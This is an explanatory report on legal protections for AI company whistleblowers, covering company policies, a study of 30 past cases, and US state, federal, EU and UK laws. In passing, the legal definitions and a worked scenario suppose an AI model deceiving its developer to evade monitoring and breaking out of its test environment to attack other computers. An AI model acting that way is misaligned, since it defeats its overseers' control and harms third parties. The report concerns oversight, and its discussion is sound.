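The AI Whistleblower Initiative began a campaign in July 2025 to make AI companies publish their whistleblowing policies. It asked first for the complete documents, then for evidence that the policies work. Only OpenAI had published its policy when the campaign began, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025). The campaign's more than 35 signatories argue that employees need to know the terms before they report and that the policies contain no trade secrets. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that one unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

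Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy that the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called partial. It is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed, because California's SB 53, which requires large developers to offer staff an anonymous internal channel, was about to take effect, and OpenAI said it was already revising its policy when the Initiative sent its comments.

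The Future of Life Institute scored each company's arrangements from 0 to 10 on 29 items, using both public documents and survey answers. It gave 0 where it found no information. These are some of the results:

| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of people covered | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Easy access to the policy | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
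| Reports about broken AI safety commitments | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Anonymous two-way reporting | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impartial recipient | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Explicit ban on retaliation, with examples | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Exception to NDAs for safety reports | 7 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The order of the top three means little. OpenAI scored 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy expressly offers it. Full marks on that item would raise its average to about 5.6, level with Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's score is based largely on survey answers about a policy that outsiders cannot read. The Institute also gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate route for complaints about senior executives, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative found no such route in the same document.

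The gap between xAI and the others is large enough to take more seriously, though xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so the Institute used its 2025 answers. No company scored above 0 for measuring whether its reporting system works, such as by tracking how many people who report concerns suffer retaliation.

The Initiative judged that OpenAI's new policy at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations. But it found no right of appeal and no commitment to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires. It also doubted that staff could enforce the policy's promises in court. Most American tech workers are employed "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, and a company policy does not necessarily change that.

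A company can also have a good policy and still treat its critics harshly. The Institute found Meta's policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

### Evidence from 30 earlier cases

Beri and Baker studied how whistleblowers chose whom to tell and what happened to them afterwards. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, news articles and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the reports and the apparent motives.

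Where information was missing, the study gives a range. The low figure is the result if every unknown case is a "no", and the high figure is the result if every one is a "yes".

- **Motives:** At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, 27% a financial one and at least 33% a grudge. Many had more than one.
- **Fears:** Between 43% and 83% feared retaliation, and 40–83% doubted that anyone would act on their report.
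- **Channels:** Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one outside it.
- **Retaliation:** Between 57% and 67% suffered it. Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30%, and 13–23% received death threats.
- **Careers:** Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.
- **Anonymity:** Only four people sought it. All four obtained it at first, but two later lost it.

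From these cases and earlier economic research, Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports about AI:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty.
2. Set penalties high enough to outweigh the gains from breaking the law.
3. Forbid retaliation, and ideally look for it proactively.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
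5. Accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Use strong cybersecurity to protect identities.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips.
8. Publicise it through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust by showing that it works, for example through public endorsements.
10. Consider an advice body to help people judge whether they have reasonable grounds.

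The first recommendation rests mainly on outside research, since only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them. The recommendation also would not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, because there would be no penalty from which to pay them a share.

The study sampled at random from hand-compiled lists of well-known cases, so its sample is not representative. An employee who warns her manager and gets the problem fixed does not end up on such a list. The study therefore probably exaggerates how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation and how often they eventually report to someone outside the organisation. Beri and Baker acknowledge the bias towards famous and successful cases, and think it explains much of the low rate of anonymity. They add that other research without this bias found the same move towards outside recipients.

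The sample is also small. Even if the 30 cases were a random sample of all whistleblowers, finding 17 who suffered retaliation would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%. Motives are also hard to code from news articles, although Beri tried to correct for flattering accounts by comparing several sources. The study is good evidence that retaliation is a serious risk in prominent cases, but its 57% rate is not a reliable estimate of an individual AI researcher's risk.

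### Independent advice

Several nonprofits advise insiders confidentially before they report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative connects insiders with specialised organisations and lawyers who work for free, and offers insiders grants towards their defence. Its Third Opinion service lets them anonymously ask independent technical experts a question without revealing confidential information. For example, an engineer could ask, without naming the model, how dangerous a certain kind of test failure would be. Psst.org, another nonprofit, supports whistleblowers across the tech industry. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the Californian and EU requirements for lab staff.

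These services can help someone work out whether a concern is serious and whom to tell about it. They cannot investigate the company or order it to do anything, and talking to them does not turn a later leak into a protected disclosure. Attorney-client privilege generally keeps a conversation with one's own lawyer out of court, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity for reporting suspected lawbreaking covers reports made to a lawyer. Conversations with a campaigner or technical expert usually have neither protection.

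### The usual order of steps

Advisers differ on whether to report internally at all, but a cautious sequence looks like this:

1. Consult an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious, using a personal device and account.
2. Review the NDA, the equity terms and any severance agreement.
3. Separate what she saw herself from what colleagues told her, and test the technical reasoning without revealing secrets.
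4. Find out which recipients the law protects for this particular concern.
5. Consider whether senior managers already know about the problem, and how they treated the last person who complained.
6. Report in writing to the chosen recipient, and keep a lawful record of the date and the response.
7. Go to a more independent recipient if nothing happens.

An imminent danger may leave no time for all of this, which is a reason to find a lawyer before needing one.

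Copying confidential files is a common mistake. OpenAI's policy treats taking documents outside its IT systems as theft "unless protected by law", so an employee who takes them may give the company a separate reason to dismiss her. A lawyer can advise her on whether she may keep any evidence. It is often safer to note a document's title and location so that an investigator can ask for it.

Using company equipment can also expose a whistleblower. Companies can log who opens, prints or forwards a file, and a report drafted with the company's own chatbot may leave a copy on the company's servers. Reality Winner, one of the two whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample who lost their anonymity, leaked a US intelligence document to The Intercept. According to the FBI's affidavit, investigators found that only six people had printed the document and that she had emailed the news outlet from her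 work computer.

Some people go to the press before checking whether the law protects them, and a later report to a regulator does not undo the earlier disclosure. Others describe the problem in the wrong terms. At OpenAI, describing a problem only as a safety concern may lead to a review with no formal investigation and no deadline, so someone who believes that colleagues deliberately broke a safety policy has good reason to call it misconduct.

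## Finding a law in force that protects the disclosure

Choosing a sensible recipient does not protect an employee unless a law covers her report. Four questions decide whether one does:

1. **Who is speaking?** Some laws protect only employees, and others extend to contractors and former staff.
2. **What is the report about?** Most laws cover breaches of law, and a few also cover dangers that break no law.
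3. **Who receives it?** Regulators and managers usually qualify, and journalists seldom do.
4. **How sure is she?** She does not have to be right, but most laws require reasonable grounds for her belief. A few require only good faith, meaning that she honestly believes what she reports.

She needs a satisfactory answer to all four questions under the same law. She usually cannot choose which law applies, because that depends on where she works. California's rules, for example, apply to employees whose contracts fall under California law, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

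| Law | Who | About what | To whom | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Reasonable cause |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | Breach of any law or regulation | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Reasonable cause |
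| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Breach of law, or danger to the public | Supervisors, then public bodies | Reasonable belief |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | All employees | Breach of law, or danger to staff or the public | Government agencies, supervisors, officers, directors | Good faith |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Much the same group as SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, more narrowly defined | No list of outside recipients | Reasonable cause |
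| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and some of their contractors | Fraud on shareholders, breach of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Reasonable belief |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees of listed or private companies | Breach of securities law | The SEC | Reasonable belief |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone with a working connection | Breach of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Employers, authorities, sometimes the public | Reasonable grounds |
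| UK Employment Rights Act | Employees and most other workers | Crime, breach of legal duty, danger to health or safety | Employers, listed regulators, sometimes others | Reasonable belief |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places extra duties on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count is probably out of date. Developers seldom publish their computing totals, so an employee may need inside knowledge to show that the law applies to her employer.

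The main protections belong to a "covered employee", whom the law defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes injury, death or property loss;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
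- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

LawAI thinks this definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety. A broad reading would include anyone in information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights, while a narrow one would include only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. The courts may have to decide between them. Neither reading covers contractors or the outside firms that test models for developers, although a long-term contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that she is an employee.

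A covered employee can make two kinds of protected report, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025). She can report that the developer has broken SB 53 itself, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The second kind extends California law to dangers that break no law, but the threshold is high. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

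- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points to some odd results of the definition. A risk of 49 deaths does not qualify, and hundreds of deaths might not either if they happened at different times and in different ways. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out does not count, however large. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, risks from information already available elsewhere, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

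The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The law does not protect her if she goes public, even if the danger is imminent. A protected report may also lead to no action, since the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law.

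Large frontier developers must offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The developer must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if her employer identified and dismissed her. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote a report, especially if only a few people are allowed to use the channel, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid them to try.

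Every frontier developer must also tell covered employees about their rights. It can either keep a notice posted in the workplace and send an equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or write to each covered employee every year and get an acknowledgement. The yearly letter is worth keeping because it is evidence that the company regarded the recipient as covered, although a cautious company might send it to everyone.

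An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court can make the company pay her legal fees if she wins. She can also ask a judge to restrain the company while the case continues, and needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and any order stays in force even if the company appeals. The whistleblower section does not mention damages, but LawAI expects a successful employee to recover them. The state can fine the company no more than $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53.

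### How the protection narrowed in September 2025

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to Jason Winshell's investigation for the San Francisco Public Press. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before the governor signed the bill, legislators replaced dozens of lines and limited the protections to covered employees. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee confirms that the late amendments removed contractors. The amendments also narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to cases where harm had occurred, and cut the maximum penalty under the wider law from $10 million to $1 million.

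At least one change from the early text broadened the law's coverage. A draft from the California Legislature (2025) set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, twice the final figure. But the draft would also have opened the anonymous channel to every employee.

Winshell could not find out who had asked for the cuts. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters from dozens of companies and organisations but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and said Anthropic had given "technical assistance", but this does not prove that a particular company wrote the amendments.

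Sunny Gandhi of Encode gave the clearest defence of the narrower text. Encode is a youth-led nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill, and OpenAI also demanded documents about the bill from it. Gandhi told the Public Press that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against companies. He wanted to protect the public while taking seriously developers' fears about trade secrets and about whistleblowers drawing them into disputes. Another argument for the limit, from LawAI, is that people who manage safety incidents are likely to make better-informed reports.

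The argument about trade secrets is weaker than it looks, because SB 53 protects reports only to officials and people inside the company. Protecting a product engineer who wrote to the attorney general would not have let her publish anything. The concern about disputes is stronger, since each additional protected employee could sue after a dismissal, but New York already protects all employees who report serious dangers to the public. *More on SB 53*, a post on the blog Out of Control, made the opposite criticism, arguing that California already had significant general protections and that the new ones would have serious side-effects.

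Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before anything happens, and she needs reasonable cause for her belief, not an accurate prediction. The Public Press also reported that the law protects warnings only after someone has died or been injured, unless the employee accurately predicts a catastrophe, which overstates the restriction. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which require actual harm, determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. When the newspaper asked Wiener whether the law protected people who spoke before the harm, he answered "before or after", which matches the law's text.

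The newspaper's comparison with other industries is sound about who qualifies for protection. It found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and cover safety hazards whether or not they break a law. SB 1047, the AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered contractors, advisers and board members. Other industries had protected reports of lawful dangers for years when Wiener called similar protection in AI "a very bold new step".

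### California's general statute

Labor Code section 1102.5 protects all employees in California. It covers reports to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a breach of a federal, state or local law or regulation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that the statute also protects people who testify before a public body, and that the attorney general must run a hotline for reports of possible violations.

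The statute excludes contractors and dangers that break no law. However, SB 53 made it more useful by turning several safety commitments into legal duties. Any employee, covered or not, can now report that:

- a large developer is not following the safety framework it published;
- a developer has made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk;
- a developer has failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or has failed to alert an authority within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
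- a developer has released a new model without the required transparency report.

SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees who are not covered. A product engineer who thinks a launch is reckless is therefore better off checking the company's published framework than estimating a death toll. If the company promised a test in the framework and nobody ran it, she can report a breach of law. A company's false statements are harder to report, because SB 53 excuses those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

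Section 1102.5 probably also lets all employees use the internal channel to report legal violations, since the people who run it have authority to investigate. LawAI cautions that companies might still limit access to covered employees.

### New York

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law is broader. According to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*, it covers current and former employees, and individual contractors who do not employ anyone. They may report a breach of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of victims. The law also protects people who refuse to take part in the activity. Employees can report to public bodies including courts, regulators, the police and members of Congress.

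Before she goes to a public body, though, she must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step in five situations:

- the danger is imminent and serious;
- she reasonably believes that the company would destroy or conceal evidence;
- the activity could endanger a child;
- she reasonably believes that someone would suffer physical harm if she told the supervisor;
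- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

An employee who wins can get her job back, along with lost pay and legal fees. She can also get punitive damages if the violation was wilful, malicious or wanton. She has two years to sue. If a court decides her case had no basis in law or fact, it can order her to pay the employer's legal costs.

Courts have read "danger to the public" quite strictly. In *Cueto v Jura Pentium Inc* (2025), a judge of the Supreme Court, New York County, a trial court, dismissed a claim by a woman who said her employer had fired her for complaining that her manager came to work visibly ill. He found the danger too speculative. He also noted that courts generally require a danger to the public at large, and that breaking a company's own policy is not a breach of law. LawAI, by contrast, reads section 740 as covering significant harm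 to even one person.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and a case about a sick colleague differs greatly from one about a dangerous AI model. But warnings about AI are usually forecasts, so an employer could make the same argument that they are speculation. An evaluator with repeated test results would have a much stronger case than a colleague with a general worry.

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, contains no whistleblower section, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes, but it will help whistleblowers indirectly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Once the act takes effect, a large developer that ignores its own framework will be breaking state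 law, so an employee will be able to report it under section 740. Until then, she risks getting the same answer about company policies as the woman in *Cueto*.

### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois has two layers of protection, but only the older one, its general Whistleblower Act, is in force. The Act protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer is breaking the law or creating a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. She may tell a government agency, a supervisor, a senior officer or a board member. Unlike New York, Illinois does not require her to warn a supervisor before going to an agency.

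Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's AI law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies most of SB 53's whistleblower section, including the definition of a covered employee, the catastrophic-risk threshold and the anonymous channel. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients. It leaves out SB 53's provisions on legal fees, temporary court orders and burden of proof, and creates no new right to sue, so an employee who suffers retaliation would need to rely on the general Act.

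SB 315 also amends the general Act to protect any employee who in good faith discloses a breach of the new AI law. Unlike the Act's provisions on reports to agencies and supervisors, this clause doesn't specify who may receive the disclosure. Read literally, it might protect a disclosure to a journalist, but no court has considered the question, so relying on it would be risky. Illinois does not require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework until 2028, a year later than New York.

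The whistleblower section of Connecticut's SB 5, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), took effect on 1 October 2026. Governor Ned Lamont signed the act on 27 May, as Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) reports. The act uses a similar definition of catastrophic risk but omits models that evade control. It forbids frontier developers to have rules or contracts that allow retaliation against covered employees who report such a risk, which is less direct than banning retaliation itself. The state attorney general enforces the section, and the penalty is at most $1,000 per violation.

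All these AI-specific laws could change. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, and a congressional discussion draft would suspend state laws on model development for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes. The draft would exempt laws of general application, so section 1102.5, section 740 and the older Illinois Act should survive even if Congress displaced the newer laws.

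### Federal securities law and stock listings

Federal law does not yet protect warnings about dangerous AI as such, so an employee who wants federal protection must connect the warning to something else, usually fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of companies with listed shares and of others that must file reports with the SEC. It also protects employees of subsidiaries whose results appear in the parent's accounts, including the American staff of Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns. Covered employees may report suspected shareholder fraud, breaches of SEC rules, or mail, wire or bank fraud to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor.

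The Dodd-Frank Act also covers private companies, because they too can defraud investors when they sell shares. But the employee must report to the SEC in writing before the company retaliates. Suppose a private developer tells investors it has fixed a flaw in its test environment, and an engineer knows it has not. Dodd-Frank protects her if she writes to the SEC first, but neither Act protects her if she complains only to her manager.

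Once the company lists its shares, Sarbanes-Oxley also protects her complaint to the manager. Employees also have more to report, because a listed company must publish regular accounts of its business and main risks, and must generally disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. A false account of a model's safety in one of these documents could mislead shareholders.

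A company that has candidly told investors about a danger has not defrauded them about it, so an employee should explain in her report what the company told investors, why it was false and why an investor would care.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires every member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone some of the Act's duties for high-risk systems would not change the whistleblower article or its date. Each country applies the Directive through its own legislation, so an employee in Dublin would rely on Irish law.

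The Directive protects a wider group than any of the American laws. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as people who work for suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer at work because of the report. SB 53 has no such protection for them, which LawAI regards as a real deterrent in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

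Under the Directive, a report must concern a breach of law, but a breach can include an act that defeats the purpose of a rule, and a report can be based on a reasonable suspicion that a breach is very likely to occur. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the EU's code of practice for these developers treats loss of control over a model as one such risk. A danger that would break no US law may therefore indicate a breach of EU law.

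The whistleblower can report inside the company or go straight to a national authority or the relevant EU body. The Directive also protects her if she goes public, provided that one of these conditions holds:

- she reported to an authority, whether or not she told her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases;
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage;
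- she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

If she then loses her job, she has to show that she made a protected report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted for duly justified reasons. American law generally requires the employee to show first that her report contributed to the dismissal. The Directive also prevents employers from using a contract to waive these rights, and it protects a whistleblower from liability for disclosing confidential information if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of the law.

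### The United Kingdom

The UK is no longer bound by EU law and relies on the Employment Rights Act 1996, which Parliament amended in 1998 to protect whistleblowers. The Act covers employees, agency staff and many contractors. To be protected, they must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to someone's health or safety, environmental damage, or an attempt to conceal one of these. A danger to health or safety does not have to be unlawful or affect many people.

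A worker can tell her employer, a lawyer or a regulator on an official list. The UK has no dedicated AI regulator, so it may be hard to find a listed body responsible for the problem. She can sometimes go to the press, but the conditions are stricter. Normally she must not be acting for personal gain, and going public must be reasonable. She must also normally have told her employer or a listed regulator already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The Act voids any contract term so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure, which matters to staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters.

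### One warning under every law

Suppose an evaluator at a large frontier developer finds that a new model could break out of its test environment and attack other companies' computers. She estimates the damage at $200 million and expects no deaths or injuries. She warns her manager, who does nothing, and then reports the danger to the appropriate government authority. A product engineer reads the test results and does the same, and neither of them talks to a journalist.

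| Law | Evaluator | Product engineer | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, as a catastrophic risk | Probably not | No | The damage is below $1 billion, and the engineer is probably not a covered employee |
| California law, as a breach of law | Yes, if there is a breach | Yes, if there is a breach | For example, the company ignored its own published framework |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Whether damage to computers endangers public health or safety |
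| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Uncertain | Uncertain | The same question, though good faith is enough |
| Connecticut SB 5 | No | No | The damage is below $1 billion |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only if the company is listed and misled shareholders | Same | What the company told investors |
| Dodd-Frank | Only if she told the SEC about a breach of securities law | Same | Whether she wrote to the SEC before the retaliation |
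| EU Directive | Probably | Probably | Whether the facts suggest a breach of the AI Act |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Uncertain | Uncertain | Whether anyone's health or safety is in danger, or the company is breaching a legal duty |

The evaluator's job title gives her almost no advantage on these facts, even though she belongs to the group that SB 53 was written to protect. The $1 billion threshold excludes her whether or not she would otherwise be covered.

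She might argue that $200 million is only her central estimate. Suppose she thinks there is a two-in-three chance that a break-out would cause between about $74 million and $544 million in damage. If the possible losses follow a lognormal distribution, which allows for occasional losses many times larger than the typical one, there is about a 5% chance that a break-out would cause more than $1 billion in damage. If the chance of a break-out is 10%, the overall chance of more than $1 billion in damage is about 0.5%. No court has decided whether a risk of that size is "material" under SB 53. An employee who writes only "$200 million" in her report will find it harder to make this argument later.

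Small changes in the facts affect protection more than which of the two employees makes the disclosure. If the model could reach hospital computers, both would have a much stronger case in New York, Illinois and the UK, because patients' safety would be at risk. If the company's framework promised to isolate the model during tests but the company did not, both could report a breach of law in California. The evaluator and the engineer should mention such facts if they are true and they can support them, because the same test results may qualify for protection when described one way but not another.

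If the evaluator worked for an outside testing firm, she would have less protection in the United States. SB 53 would not cover her, and section 740 would generally protect her only against retaliation by her own employer, so the developer could cancel the firm's contract. In the EU she could still claim protection, because the Directive covers people who work for suppliers and forbids companies from ending a supplier's contract in retaliation.

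## What the pending federal bills would change

Someone who reports a dangerous AI model today has different rights in California, New York and Illinois, and few or none in many other states. The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, with H.R. 3460 as its House version) would create a single federal protection without requiring a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The bill has not become law, so employees cannot rely on it yet.

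### What an employee could report

The bill covers three kinds of information:

- a violation of federal law "related to or committed during the development, deployment, or use" of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could allow someone to acquire a state-of-the-art AI system, by theft or other means.

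The bill calls the first two "AI violations" and the third an "AI security vulnerability". The employee needs only to reasonably believe that the conduct she reports fits one of these descriptions.

A security lapse can qualify even if it breaks no law. For example, an engineer could report that dozens of colleagues can copy the weights of the company's newest model onto personal laptops. The system must match or exceed the state of the art at the time of the lapse, so she could not use this category for a much older model. The category also doesn't cover a model that attacks outside computers on its own, because nobody acquires the model.

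Such an attack would have to qualify as a "substantial and specific danger," a phrase from the law that protects federal employees. Gitau and colleagues point out that courts have interpreted the phrase for three decades. Unlike that law, the bill also requires the employee to be reporting a failure to "appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues object that the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, that the employee would have to prove two things instead of one, and that a company could point to any cosmetic measure as its response.

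The reasonable-belief requirement weakens the second objection, since an employee would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. Timing may be a bigger problem. Suppose an evaluator discovers on Monday that a model can break out of its test environment and tells her manager that day. A court that read the text literally might find that her first warning described no violation, because the company had not yet had a chance to respond. If the manager tells her on Friday to drop the subject, a second report would fit the text much better.

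### Who would be protected

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, including the product engineer whom SB 53 probably leaves out. Covered workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor, or a colleague who they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or fix the problem. Unlike New York's law, the bill would not require them to warn the employer first.

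The ban on retaliation extends to the terms of "post-employment". That might help a former employee whom a company excludes from share sales, but a court would have to decide whether the right to take part in a sale counts as one of those terms.

### Complaints and deadlines

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, under procedures borrowed from the law that protects aviation whistleblowers. If the department had not reached a final decision after 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

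An employee can go to court only after complaining to the Labor Department. The aviation law gives workers 90 days to complain, and the bill does not extend that period, so an employee who waited a year would probably lose both routes. The deadlines for going to court are much longer. Gitau and colleagues read them as six years after the retaliation or three years after the employee learns the key facts, whichever is later, with a limit of ten years.

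A whistleblower who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers no reward for a report that leads to a penalty.

### What double back pay would be worth

Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44–57% of it in equity. Suppose an engineer at an AI company earns $560,000, half in salary and half in shares that vest during the year. The company dismisses her for making a protected report and cancels $2 million of shares she had already earned. She wins her case after 18 months without work.

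She has lost $420,000 in salary, $420,000 in shares that would have vested during those months, and the $2 million. Her total loss is $2.84 million. The award depends heavily on what the court counts, even before interest, legal costs and other damages:

| What the court awards | Amount | Share of her loss |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the salary | $840,000 | 30% |
| Twice the salary and twice the shares that would have vested | $1.68 million | 59% |
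| Twice the salary, plus the cancelled shares | $2.84 million | 100% |
| Twice the salary, twice the shares that would have vested, plus the cancelled shares | $3.68 million | 130% |

The bill does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues think its wording probably allows an employee to recover both vested and unvested shares, but they warn that courts have often treated such losses as speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, a California appeal court held that stock options are not wages. A court would also have to choose a date for valuing the shares. If the company's value doubled during the case, the cancelled shares would have risen from $2 million to $4 million.

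The treatment of equity would matter even more if the engineer found a new job quickly, because courts usually subtract what a dismissed worker earns elsewhere from her back pay. If she earned $280,000 in a new job during the 18 months, her lost salary would fall to $140,000 and the doubled amount to $280,000, but she would still be without the $2 million in equity.

None of these awards would hurt a large developer much. Gitau and colleagues use a figure of $6 billion a year for a company's spending on stock pay, and even $3.68 million is about 0.06% of that.

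### Where the bill and the defence amendment stand

The bill has support from both parties. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists three Republican and four Democratic senators as sponsors. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, named Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu as leaders of the House version. Sen. Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the bill, in favour of it.

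Despite this support, the bill has not had a vote. As of 21 May 2026, Bill Sponsor, another tracking site, listed only two Senate actions: the bill's introduction and its referral to Cassidy's committee, both on 15 May 2025. No later action was known as of early December 2026.

Grassley and Coons tried a faster route in June 2026 by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but the original bill already covered them. Amendments are easy to propose, and the Congressional Record (2026) for 23 June contains more than 100 to the same defence bill, including on unrelated subjects such as wilderness areas in Colorado. The Senate ordered them to "lie on the table", which leaves them available for later debate but gives them no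 effect.

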